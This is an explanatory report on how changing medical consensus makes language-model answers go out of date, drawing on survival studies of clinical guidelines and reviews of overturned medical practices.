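# How changing expert consensus shapes the errors of language models

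## What knowledge decay means for a language model

A large language model is a program that generates text using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of existing writing. Its developers stop collecting that writing months before they release the model, and people go on using it for a year or more. Expert advice keeps changing during that time. Knowledge decay is the resulting loss of accuracy, when an answer that agreed with expert consensus at the time the training text appeared no longer agrees with it when somebody asks. This process is easier to see in medicine because medical bodies publish their advice in dated documents and often state what they changed and why. The dates might also make it possible to forecast a model's errors, which may cluster on topics where advice has a long history of changing.

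### One recommendation, before and after

In early 2021 the Society of Breast Imaging, a US professional body, suggested that women schedule a routine mammogram before their first COVID-19 vaccine dose or four to six weeks after the second. The vaccines can make lymph nodes in the armpit swell, and a swollen node on a mammogram can also be a sign of cancer. In February 2022 the society dropped the advice. Grimm, Srini and colleagues (2022), in *Revised SBI Recommendations for the Management of Axillary Adenopathy*, explain that the society wrote the first version to spare women needless follow-up tests and biopsies, but had almost no data at the time. By 2022 radiologists had studied the swelling, and one study, summarised in RSNA's *No Need to Delay Mammogram after COVID Vaccine* (2022), found it in 44% of 1,217 vaccinated patients. In some of them it lasted up to 43 weeks, so a six-week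 wait would not always avoid it. Many women had also already missed screening during the pandemic.

Models that differ only in when their training text ends can give different answers. If the text ends in late 2021, it contains only the advice to wait, and the model will most likely repeat it. If it ends in spring 2022, it contains both versions, but the old advice began appearing on hospital websites and in news stories a year earlier, so the model could give either answer or mix the two. By 2026 the newer advice has had four years to spread, so a model with a cutoff that year is much more likely to answer correctly. It could still be wrong, because undated pages with the old advice can enter the training text of any later model. One such page, DenseBreast-info's *When should I schedule my screening mammogram?*, tells women to book before the first dose or at least four weeks after the second.

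Researchers have seen the first of these outcomes in practice. In February 2023, a team asked ChatGPT 25 questions about breast cancer screening, three times each, according to the University of Maryland School of Medicine's *ChatGPT Could Help Answer Health Questions, Per Study*. Three radiologists judged the responses appropriate for 22 of the questions. On the question about vaccination, ChatGPT advised a delay of four to six weeks, which the society had stopped recommending a year earlier. ChatGPT's models at the time had training cutoffs in 2021.

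### How a model acquires a fact

During training, a model repeatedly receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next word a little more probable. A fact is present in the model to the extent that the parameters make the right continuation likely, and is not stored in a separate table.

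In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues wrote passages about invented entities, such as a government of Mars, so that the facts would be new to the model. They then resumed training OLMo, a model with public training data, and inserted the passages. In one version they inserted the same passage ten times, 100 training steps apart; in others they used paraphrases or inserted the passage only once. Each encounter immediately raised the probability of the correct words, but part of the gain faded as training continued on other text. A fact that appears often gets its next boost before the last one has worn off, while a rare fact may fade almost completely between encounters. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) fits this account, showing that how often a fact occurs in the training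 text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it.

Developers usually train language models on old and new documents mixed together rather than in date order. When expert advice changes, a page with the new advice makes the old wording less probable in similar contexts, and the next page with the old advice makes it more probable again. The basic training procedure does not favor newer documents over older ones.

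### Training cutoffs, closed-book answers and retrieval

A model's training data contains little or no text from after its training cutoff. Developers publish a cutoff date, but a single date is a simplification. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the end of the training data from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the two dates are five months apart. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 for the end of the training data, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives February 2025 for the reliable knowledge cutoff.

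The cutoff can also differ from one source of text to another. *Dated Data* (2024) measures how well a model predicts successive versions of the same resource and takes the date of the best-predicted version as the effective cutoff for that resource. Training data can hold older versions than the published cutoff suggests. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered in advance. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, which has a declared cutoff of January 2025, dropped in February 2023 and much more steeply in December 2024. The model's knowledge of events was therefore only partial for almost two years before its declared cutoff. A guideline from 2024 may be only weakly represented in the model, even though it falls within the declared training period.

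A language model answering closed-book relies only on its parameters. With retrieval, software first finds documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses that text when it answers. Retrieval doesn't change the parameters. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) builds on this distinction with three test conditions. The model gets no guideline text in the closed-book condition, the old recommendation in the prior-only condition, and the old recommendation plus evidence from the updated guideline in the full-evidence condition.

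Many systems in use in late 2026 can search the web or a medical library, so closed-book results describe only part of what users encounter. They still matter because web search is an optional tool that an organisation's administrator can switch off, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, and because a model with search may fail to recognise that a question is time-sensitive, as Pęzik and colleagues warn. Search can also retrieve the wrong document. *Position* (2026) reports an answer from OpenEvidence, a clinical question-answering tool that cites guidelines, which relied on guidance from 2018 and did not indicate that newer guidelines might treat the same laboratory measurements differently. Zeng and colleagues found that even a model with the right document in its input can miss part of the change.

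### What stands behind a piece of medical advice

In a clinical guideline, a professional or public body advises clinicians on how to manage a condition, usually through many separate recommendations. The evidence behind these comes from individual studies. The most trusted design for comparing treatments is the randomized trial, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, so that the groups differ in little else. In a systematic review, researchers set a question in advance, collect the relevant studies, judge their quality and combine their findings. A level of evidence is a grade for how well supported a recommendation is, from several randomized trials at the top to expert opinion at the bottom.

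The advice on aspirin shows how an expert panel combines a rating of certainty, which describes the evidence, with a letter grade that adds a judgement about benefit and harm. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), whose recommendations are independent of the government, advises on whether people without heart disease should take a low dose daily to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. For its latest update, *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022), the panel commissioned a systematic review, which found 13 randomized trials of the benefits with 161,680 participants. Aspirin lowered the risk of heart attack and stroke but did not reduce deaths. Low doses raised the rate of major bleeding in the stomach and gut by 58%. The panel concluded "with moderate certainty" that starting aspirin at 60 or older has no net benefit, and recommended against it (grade D). For people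 aged 40 to 59 with a raised risk, it found a small net benefit and left the decision to the individual (grade C).

The 2021 mammogram advice was at the other end of the scale because it rested on expert opinion, and it lasted about a year. However, weakly supported advice does not always change first. The aspirin recommendation had large trials behind it and still changed several times. NEJM Journal Watch traces it from 1989 through a stronger version in 2009 to weaker ones in 2016 and 2022, the last after three major trials published in 2018.

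### Revision, reversal and contested evidence

A revision is any change to a recommendation between two versions of a guideline. A reversal is narrower and occurs only when better evidence shows that an accepted practice is useless, harmful or no better than what it replaced. In the aspirin update, the advice for people in their fifties changed from starting aspirin to making an individual decision, which is a plain revision. For people in their sixties, it changed from making an individual decision to not starting, which is much closer to a reversal.

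The difference affects any attempt to predict errors from counts of changes, because many revisions leave the old answer usable. Zeng and colleagues sorted 1,709 revisions into 12 forms, including changes of dose, of strength and of the eligible population. The most common form, with 541 cases, was adding a recommendation. A model that wasn't trained on the added recommendation may give an incomplete answer, but it has no old rule on that point to repeat. A new review can also answer an open question without overturning any accepted practice. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) gives the example of long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections. A review in 2011 called for better studies, and its successor in 2019 concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly.

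Evidence is contested when competent experts, trials or guidelines disagree at the same time, which is different from knowledge decay. For example, US bodies differ on breast cancer screening. A question can stay contested for decades without any guideline changing, and during that time there is no single current answer that a model could fail to give.

### Four ways to be wrong

A model can be wrong because the consensus changed after its cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. It answered using higher, less protective US thresholds and did not mention that this level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, after what they give as the model's likely cutoff, October 2023. Such answers can be hard to spot because the model can give good reasons for them. *Dense Clinical Contrasts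 Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case from oncology. In 2024, the European urology guideline told doctors to consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some patients with advanced urothelial cancer, but the 2025 edition removed it after the withdrawal of the US approval for that use. A model whose cutoff came before this change can defend the drug with evidence that was valid in 2024.

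A change after the cutoff does not always produce an error. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that models followed some recommendations published after the models were released. One recommendation from 2025 resembled advice in a 2019 consensus paper on pregnancy after weight-loss surgery, which could have been in the models' training data.

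In other cases the consensus changed before the cutoff, but the old view still dominates the training text. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples outside medicine from Llama 2, for which it uses a cutoff of September 2022. Asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, the model named Tom Wolf, who left office after the cutoff. It also named Toshiba as the owner of the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, although Sharp already owned the company. The correct owner was public knowledge well before the cutoff, so the cutoff cannot explain the second error. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a likely mechanism, in which an imbalance in the training text can make a false continuation more probable than the correct one, particularly when the correct fact is rare or worded inconsistently.

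A third failure arises when experts disagree and the model presents one side as settled. In the Maryland study, ChatGPT gave the American Cancer Society's screening recommendations and left out the differing ones from the USPSTF and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Such an answer can mislead readers into thinking the experts agree, even when each statement in it is accurate.

Finally, the model may invent an answer because it never learned the right one. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models are more likely to fabricate when a concept is rarer in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing make this worse, because the usual scoring rewards a lucky guess and gives no credit for admitting ignorance.

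Errors with different causes can look identical in a model's output. Telling them apart requires knowing when the consensus changed, when the model's training data ends, and roughly what that data contained. An answer is outdated, in the strict sense, if it was once correct by expert consensus but no longer is. A model can give such an answer only because the consensus changed after its cutoff or because older text dominated its training data.

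### The forecasting claim

The hypothesis is that a model answering comparable questions closed-book should make more errors on topics whose guidance changes fast than on topics whose guidance changes slowly. The speed of change is a hazard rate, the chance per year that a recommendation still valid today stops being valid. If the hazard rate *h* is constant, the share of recommendations that stop being valid within *t* years of the cutoff is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*. For two hypothetical topics with rates of 2% and 10%, about 4% and 19% of the recommendations, respectively, would no longer hold two years after the cutoff. Only some of these lead to errors, since the model may have learned the newer view from literature published before the cutoff.

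This calculation depends heavily on the model's age. Anthropic lists a cutoff of June 2026 for all four of its current models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a cutoff of April 30, 2026. Half a year after the cutoff, the same two topics would have lost only about 1% and 5%. For a newly trained model, then, most of a forecast's value has to come from changes that happened before the cutoff. The argument for those changes is less direct. When a topic changes often, the training text contains several superseded versions, and the latest version has had the least time to spread.

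The claim is weaker for the other errors. Guidelines may change often on contested topics, but they can also stay the same through long disputes. Errors from ignorance could even be more common where guidance rarely changes. For example, guidance on a rare disease that few people study may hardly ever change, yet models may do badly on it because so little text exists. Fast-changing subjects such as COVID-19 attract a great deal of writing, which helps a model learn them. A fair test therefore has to count outdated answers separately from errors in general, and check whether the rate of change predicts errors that the amount of text on a topic does not.

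## Survival studies: how long clinical recommendations stay valid

The yearly rates of 2% and 10% in the forecasting example were hypothetical. Rates can be measured with survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients live. Researchers have applied it to whole guidelines, single recommendations, systematic reviews and the conclusions of individual studies. Their results imply average rates from about 1.5% to more than 50% a year. The rates vary partly because some subjects change faster than others, and partly because the teams counted different things as the end of a recommendation's life.

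### The survival function and the hazard rate

The survival function *S*(*t*) is the share of recommendations still valid *t* years after the start. It starts at 1 and never rises. Many recommendations are still valid when a study ends, so researchers know only that they lasted at least that long. Statisticians call these recommendations censored. The Kaplan–Meier method, the usual way to draw the curve, includes a censored recommendation until its follow-up ends. Each time a recommendation stops being valid, the method multiplies *S* by the share of recommendations under observation that remained valid. If one of 50 stops being valid, for example, *S* falls to 98% of its previous value.

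If the hazard rate stays constant at *h*, then *S*(*t*) = exp(−*ht*). At 6% a year, 74% of recommendations would still be valid after five years. Solving for *h* gives *h* = −ln *S*(*t*) / *t*, which converts any published survival figure into an average rate. The median life is 0.693 / *h*.

The earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*, counts time in whole years, while this one allows an item to fail at any moment. At low rates they give nearly the same result. For example, a continuous annual rate of 6.3% means a 6.1% chance of failing within a year. The rate may not be constant, but comparing the rates in successive periods gives a quick check.

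### Whole guidelines

Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the agency for healthcare research and quality clinical practice guidelines*, examined 17 guidelines from this US government agency that were still in circulation. They surveyed the 170 members of the original panels, 71% of whom replied, and searched for newer evidence up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, and three were still valid. The team could not reach a conclusion about the remaining guideline. An estimated 90% of guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 4.6) and 50% after 5.8 years (5.0 to 6.6).

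The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the National Health Service in England and Wales, found similar results for its own guidelines. Alderson, Alderson and Tan (2012), in *Survival Analysis of the Life-Span of NICE Clinical Practice Guidelines*, estimated that 86% were still up to date three years after publication and that the median lifespan was 60 months (51 to 69).

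In both studies, guidelines went out of date faster after the first few years. Shekelle's figures imply a rate of about 3% a year for the first 3.6 years and about 27% a year from then until 5.8 years. The NICE figures imply 5% a year for the first three years and about 27% a year for the next two. The US study covered only 17 guidelines, so its exact rates deserve little trust, but the NICE figures show the same pattern.

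The most likely reason is that a guideline contains dozens of recommendations, and one failure seldom makes the whole document outdated. Consider a hypothetical guideline with ten recommendations, each failing independently at a constant rate of 6% a year, which reviewers call outdated once three have failed. Its chance of becoming outdated is under 2% in the first year but 22% in the fifth, if it has lasted that long, even though the rate for each recommendation stays the same. About 78% of such guidelines would pass a review at three years and 50% at five, which is not far from what NICE found.

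A guideline's median life is therefore not a substitute for the rate at which its recommendations fail. A median of five years converts to a rate of 14% a year, more than twice the 6% in the example.

The two teams also gave different advice based on similar curves. Shekelle's team recommended a check every three years. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (Oxman, Schünemann and Fretheim, 2006) reports that the team based this on the lower end of the interval for when one guideline in ten would be out of date. Alderson and colleagues expected a three-year review to find only 14% of guidelines in need of updating, so they suggested longer intervals, with a way for outsiders to trigger an earlier review.

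### Single recommendations

A team in Spain followed 113 recommendations from four guidelines in the country's national programme, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity. About four years after the original literature searches, which were done in 2007 or 2008, the team searched again for randomized trials and systematic reviews and retrieved 39,136 references. Two clinical experts and a methodologist looked for "key" references that could trigger an update. The team counted each recommendation as valid from the original search until its first key reference appeared. By that rule, 25 of the 113 needed updating.

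Here the rate falls with age. It averages 6.3% a year over the four years, but starts above 8% and ends near 4%.

| Years since the literature search | Still valid | Rate during that year | Prediction from two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 8.3% | 91.8% |
| 2 | 85.7% | 7.1% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 81.3% | 5.3% | 81.4% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 4.4% | 77.9% |

The decline may be due to chance, since it is based on roughly nine failures in the first year and four in the last. A constant annual rate of 6.3% would leave 93.9% of recommendations valid after one year, well inside the confidence interval of 86.9% to 97.0%.

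If the decline is real, the simplest explanation is that fragile recommendations fail early, leaving mostly durable ones. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a fifth of the recommendations failed at 40% a year and the rest at 2%. These figures match the data very closely, although other mixtures would also fit four data points. In such a mixture, almost no recommendation has the average rate of 6.3%, so a useful forecast would have to identify the fragile ones.

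In the Spanish data, recommendations with many new studies linked to them were more likely to need an update, and accounted for 18 of the 25 that did. Guideline topic, strength of recommendation and clinical purpose showed no association with needing an update. This suggests that topic may not help predict which recommendations will go out of date, but a sample with four guidelines and 25 outdated recommendations could easily miss a real difference.

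A recommendation can also need an update without being wrong. Of the 69 key references, 46 changed the quality of the evidence behind a recommendation. Only nine changed the direction of the advice, and all nine concerned a single recommendation on drugs for depression. The experts and the methodologist often disagreed about which references were key. Their agreement score was between 0.1 and 0.2, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they settled their differences in meetings.

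Another approach is to wait for the guideline body to publish a new version and compare it with the old one. In *Updated recommendations*, Martínez García, McFarlane and colleagues (2014) compared versions of nine NICE guidelines, with 1,106 original recommendations and a median of 7.2 years between versions. NICE replaced 78 recommendations (7.1%) and deleted 124 (11.2%). If all the others count as still valid, recommendations went out of date at a rate of about 2.8% a year.

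But NICE had not formally reviewed the evidence for 783 of the recommendations, or 70.8%. It replaced or deleted 202 of the 229 that it did review. The true share of outdated recommendations must lie between those extremes, because NICE presumably chose to review the parts where it expected change.

Some of the replacements were substantial. The 2004 fertility guideline advised clinicians to tell women that the hormones human chorionic gonadotrophin and progesterone each improved pregnancy rates after one form of IVF. The 2013 version recommends only progesterone. Other replacements were cosmetic. Of the 33 with a recorded reason, 11 reflected a change in writing style and 21 reflected new evidence.

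### Strong recommendations in cardiology

Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) studied only class I recommendations, the strongest that the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association make. Class I means that clinicians should use the treatment or procedure. Four reviewers took all 619 class I recommendations from 11 of the two organizations' guidelines, published between 1998 and 2007, and looked for them in the next version of each guideline.

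Of the 619 recommendations, the next version kept 495 (80.0%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9.2%) and omitted 67 (10.8%). NEJM's summary, *Poor Retention of Guideline Recommendations* (2014), gives the omitted share as 20%, which wrongly includes the 57 that were downgraded or reversed. Medical Xpress (2014) splits the 9.2% into 8.9% downgraded and 0.3% reversed, which would mean about two outright reversals.

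The median interval between versions was six years, according to a physician's commentary on KevinMD (2014). The same 619 recommendations therefore give three quite different rates:

- 3.7% a year if any loss of class I status counts, including omission
- 1.6% a year if only downgrades and reversals count
- about 0.05% a year if only reversals count

Estimates of how long recommendations stay valid depend a good deal on how a study treats omissions. A panel may drop a recommendation because it is wrong or because it has become too obvious to print. The NICE comparison suggests that error is often not the reason. Among 13 deletions with a recorded explanation, the most common reason, given in four cases, was that the recommendation fell outside the guideline's scope.

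Neuman's team also found large differences between guidelines. One kept 94.1% of its class I recommendations and another only 15.4%, which correspond to loss rates of roughly 1% and 31% a year if both pairs of versions were six years apart. The lower figure is based on a small number of recommendations, with an interval from 1.9% to 45.4%, and comparing the two extremes of eleven guidelines exaggerates the difference. Still, chance alone would rarely produce this much variation (*P* < .001). This result supports forecasting by topic much more strongly than the Spanish one does, and it comes from a larger sample.

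Panels also kept more of the recommendations that had stronger evidence: 90.5% of those with several randomized trials, 81.0% of those with one trial or observational data, and 73.7% of those resting on opinion. Over six years, these figures correspond to losses of about 1.7%, 3.5% and 5.1% a year. Some guidelines have both weaker evidence and faster turnover, so the team repeated the comparison, adjusting for differences between guidelines. The odds of a downgrade, reversal or omission were then 3.14 times as high for opinion as for several trials, and 3.49 times as high for one trial or observational data, which therefore had no visible advantage over opinion.

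### Living guidelines for COVID-19

Guideline bodies normally wait years between revisions, which makes it hard to tell when a recommendation stopped being valid. A living guideline avoids much of this problem because its developers search for new evidence continuously and update individual recommendations as needed. NICE ran its COVID-19 guidelines this way, with weekly searches. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, followed all 1,182 recommendations in 26 guidelines from March 2020 to August 2022.

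NICE updated or withdrew the recommendations at an average rate of 0.00155 per recommendation per day, or about 56% a year. Compounded continuously, that rate gives a recommendation a 43% chance of being updated or withdrawn within a year. The median life was 739 days.

A quarter of the recommendations were no longer valid by day 332 and half by day 739, but the next quarter lapsed within six weeks, by day 781. At a constant rate, the median survival time would have been only 448 days. Over half of the recommendations concerned the organisation of services during the pandemic, and withdrawals were common among these. The rapid losses after day 739 therefore probably owe more to NICE removing pandemic arrangements than to new medical findings.

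Advice on drugs is a better guide to the pace of the science. Its median life was 335 days, compared with 775 days for other interventions such as breathing support and rehabilitation. Even for drugs, though, an update did not necessarily change the advice. The team counted 791 major updates, some of which added new studies to NICE's analysis without changing the wording, and 163 minor ones, such as repaired links and clearer phrasing.

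Recommendations backed by quantitative studies lasted a median of 321 days, while those based on committee consensus lasted 739, the reverse of the pattern in cardiology. Part of the gap arose because many of the consensus recommendations were about services, which tended to last longer. But among recommendations on interventions alone, the medians were still 205 days for quantitative evidence and 354 for consensus.

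### Systematic reviews and the conclusions of individual studies

Guidelines draw on systematic reviews, which also go out of date. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) checked 100 reviews from 1995 to 2005, each combining trials of a drug, device or procedure, for signals that they needed updating. A signal could be quantitative, such as a main result gaining or losing statistical significance or changing in size by at least half, or qualitative, such as new information about harm. The median time from publication to a signal was 5.5 years (4.6 to 7.6), which converts to a rate of 12.6% a year.

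Reviews on cardiovascular topics reached a signal at 2.7 times the rate of the others, and reviews whose original trials had inconsistent results did so at 2.15 times the rate. But the team found no feature of a review that significantly predicted a signal within two years.

*Most Cochrane reviews have not been updated for more than 5 years* counted 7,931 reviews in August 2020 in the main database of Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews. Their median age was 5.3 years. If Cochrane reviews went out of date as fast as Shojania's 100 reviews, nearly half of those at the median age would already have needed an update.

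The clinical conclusions that lasted longest, by far, come from liver medicine. In *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002) collected 474 conclusions from articles on cirrhosis and hepatitis published between 1945 and 1999. In 2000, six liver specialists who did not know the date, journal or authors judged 60% of the conclusions still true, 19% obsolete and 21% false. The half-life was 45 years, which means that about 1.5% of the conclusions still considered true were lost each year.

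The original method probably overstated early survival. The team knew when an article appeared and what the specialists thought of it in 2000, but not when opinion had changed. A conclusion published in 1950 and refuted in 1960 counted as having lasted 50 years. This would also help explain a strange drop at the end of the curve, from 50% at 45 years to 26% at 50 years. *Keeping up with medical 'truth'* (Clough, 2002) quotes the 26% figure.

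Poynard, Thabut and colleagues (2010) accepted the criticism in a follow-up, *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, and estimated the year each conclusion failed. The half-life remained 45 years, with 85% of conclusions surviving at 20 years and 52% at 40. When the specialists revisited their verdicts in 2009, they changed only five of the 474, including three conclusions they had judged true in 2000. Those three changes amount to about 0.1% a year of the conclusions judged true in 2000, although asking people to amend an old verdict makes them more likely to keep it.

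Surprisingly, liver conclusions from high-quality studies lasted no longer than those from weaker ones. Conclusions from meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, lasted less well than those from randomized trials or non-randomized studies: 57% survived 20 years, against 85% and 87%. Among randomized trials, 68% of conclusions of no benefit or difference survived 50 years, compared with 14% of positive ones.

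### Why the lifespans differ

The table gives each result as an average rate. These rates are only loosely comparable because the second column differs from row to row.

| What the researchers followed | What ended its life | Average rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions about liver disease | Specialists consider it obsolete or false | 1.5% |
| Class I cardiology recommendations | Downgrade or reversal | 1.6% |
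| The same cardiology recommendations | Downgrade, reversal or omission | 3.7% |
| Spanish recommendations | A new study that could trigger an update | 6.3% |
| US guidelines | New evidence makes the guideline outdated | 12% |
| Systematic reviews | A signal that the review needs updating | 12.6% |
| NICE guidelines | The guideline is no longer up to date | 14% |
| NICE COVID-19 recommendations | Any update or withdrawal | 56% |

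Studies generally find shorter survival times when they count smaller changes as the end of a recommendation or conclusion. A living guideline records even small revisions. The main conclusion of a liver study can fail in fewer ways, and Poynard's team counted a conclusion as true when opinion was split three to three between true and not true. Many revisions leave the old advice usable, so counting all of them is the wrong way to predict a language model's outdated answers. But counting only reversals is too strict, because a model can also get a downgrade from "should" to "may" wrong.

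The date from which survival is measured matters almost as much. Shojania's team measured its reviews from two dates. Within one year of publication, 15% of the reviews had a signal, and within two years 23% did, so the rate appears to fall. When measured from the end of the literature search, the figures are 4% and 11%, so the rate appears to rise. The difference comes largely from the 7% of reviews that already had a signal when they were published.

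Guidelines also begin to age before they are published. *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines* found a median of 25 months between a guideline's literature search and its publication. On the Spanish curve, a key reference would have appeared for about 14% of recommendations in that time. A model trained on such a guideline the week it came out would therefore already have learned some ageing advice.

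New advice also lags behind new evidence. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* traced 22 new treatments that entered German cancer guidelines between 2022 and 2024. When a large, late-stage (phase III) trial supported the treatment, the recommendation came an average of 1.7 years after the trial was published. The delay was three years when the support came from earlier-stage trials. The Spanish team dated a recommendation's failure to the new study, while Neuman's team dated it to the new guideline, so this delay may explain part of the difference between their rates. A model whose training data ends during the delay may have been trained on the trial but not the recommendation.

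Recommendations also change faster in some subjects than in others, whichever definition is used. The US cancer network's guideline on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, went through 50 versions between 2000 and April 2021, or about one every five months, according to *The lifecycle and evolution of new regimens*. New drug combinations were listed a median of 15 months after the first data on them appeared. Martínez García and colleagues, however, worked with NICE guidelines that went seven years without a new version. Some of this difference comes from how fast the science changes and some from how often the publisher updates its guidelines, so a topic can look stable because nobody has revisited it.

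Evidence grade is harder to use as a predictor. Recommendations backed by more trials lasted longer in cardiology but less long in the COVID-19 guidelines, and the strength of a recommendation made no difference in the Spanish sample. A plausible explanation is that survival depends on both how much new research arrives and how easily it overturns existing recommendations. A recommendation backed by several consistent trials is hard to overturn, but fields that produce trials tend to keep producing them, while consensus advice on a question nobody studies can last indefinitely.

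New research usually confirms the old advice. Oxman and colleagues describe how a year of monitoring 20 cancer guidelines turned up 80 pieces of new evidence. Nineteen contributed to changes in six of the guidelines, and the rest supported the existing recommendations.

The grade is therefore most informative within a single field, where new research arrives at roughly the same rate for every recommendation. Even there, the group of durable recommendations can be small. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines*, which covers 2013 to 2024, found that only 3% to 9% of recommendations on heart rhythm, congenital and valve disease, and general cardiology had the top level of evidence.

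## Reviews of overturned practices and changed conclusions

Survival studies follow a set of recommendations over time, while reviews of reversals start from trials of treatments that doctors already use. These reviews have found that 40% of established practices fail when researchers test them. This figure covers only the practices tested, so it doesn't measure the share of all medicine that is wrong.

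### How researchers find reversals

In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) read all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010, of which 1,344 concerned a medical practice. They counted an established practice as reversed if it did no better than a lesser therapy, and as reaffirmed if it did better. Of the 363 articles on established practices, 146 (40.2%) were reversals, 138 (38.0%) were reaffirmations, and 79 were inconclusive.

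*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. The researchers found 3,017 randomized trials of a medical practice. They set aside 1,373 trials of practices used only in research, then another 1,229 with positive or inconclusive results, which left 415 tentative reversals. They looked for a systematic review on the same question for each reversal and dropped the 19 that a review refuted. Four physicians checked the remaining 396.

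Reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on 109, and the team found no review for the other 78. Reviews that reached a clear conclusion agreed with the trial in 209 of 228 cases. Some of that agreement comes from the method, because a review could confirm a reversal only if it included the trial.

*The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) applied nearly the same method to three cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. It found 64 reversals among 1,542 randomized trials. Drugs accounted for 28 of them, radiotherapy or radiology for 10, and procedures for 9.

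| | One general journal, 2001–2010 | Three general journals, 2003–2017 | Three cancer journals, 2009–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles or trials on a medical practice | 1,344 | 3,017 | 1,542 |
| Of these, on an established practice | 363 (27%) | 1,644 (54%) | 495 (32%) |
| Reversals | 146 | 396 | 64 |
| Reversals as a share of tests of established practices | 40% | 24% | 13% |
| Reversals as a share of all the articles or trials | 11% | 13% | 4% |

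The two general counts nearly agree in the last row. They differ in the row above largely because Herrera-Perez and colleagues classified twice as large a share of practices as established. They accepted any practice with documented use outside research, even if few doctors used it, a definition they acknowledge may be broad. A broad definition probably includes more recent treatments, and trials of new treatments in the first count usually succeeded (756 of 981).

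Qureshi (2017), in *Evidence Reversal*, repeated the first count on the same journal for 2000 to 2016, using only randomized trials, and classed 54% of 611 trials as reversals. Qureshi sorted trials only into reversals and reaffirmations, whereas the first count, which found 40%, also included 79 unclear articles in its total. Without those articles, its figure would be 51%.

### Specialties and types of treatment

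Cardiovascular disease accounts for 80 of the 396 reversals (20%), followed by public health and preventive medicine (48), critical care (45), and obstetrics and gynecology (36). Infectious disease has eight and ophthalmology one. Medications account for 129 of the reversals (33%), procedures for 81 (20%), vitamins, supplements or foods for 53 (13%), and devices for 35 (9%).

These numbers don't show where advice is most fragile, because they don't account for how many established practices researchers tested in each specialty. Cardiology may lead simply because cardiologists run many trials. Each specialty's share also depends heavily on the journal. Cardiovascular disease makes up 34% of the reversals in the *New England Journal* but only 13% to 14% in the other two journals, while preventive medicine makes up 20% in *JAMA* and 2% in the *New England Journal*.

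Oncology is the only specialty with a usable reversal rate, with 64 reversals in 495 tests (13%). That is about half the rate in the general journals, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the specialty from that of the journals, since editors of general journals may prefer trials that overturn a practice.

### Compression stockings after a stroke

One of the 396 reversals involved compression stockings for stroke patients. People who have just had a stroke are at risk of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg that can travel to the lungs. In the late 19th century, German physicians noticed that clots in veins near the skin disappeared under compression bandages. Doctors were using compression stockings by the 1930s, and their use became common after a trial published in 2000. National stroke guidelines recommended the stockings to prevent deep clots, despite a lack of trials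 in people with a recent stroke.

The *Lancet* published such a trial, CLOTS 1, in 2009. The researchers assigned about 2,500 patients, within a week of their stroke, to routine care with or without thigh-length stockings. Deep clots occurred in 10% of patients with stockings and 10.5% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Adverse events occurred in 5% of patients with stockings and 1% of those without. In 2010 a Cochrane review concluded that the evidence from trials did not support routine use of the stockings after a stroke.

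The stockings were no more effective in 2005 than in 2009, but text from before the trial would have given a model an official recommendation, a plausible mechanism and little reason to doubt that they worked.

In the oncology study, doctors had used the ineffective practices for a median of nine years before the trials that reversed them, with a range of one to 50 years. These are minimum figures, because Haslam and colleagues often had to date a practice from the first publication that documented its use.

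### Failed trials that leave the question open

Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a trial as negative if it missed its main goal or failed to show a statistically significant advantage on an outcome such as survival or quality of life. When a trial compared two established treatments, the more expensive one had to do better to avoid a negative result. A practice on the list may therefore work as well as its alternative but cost more.

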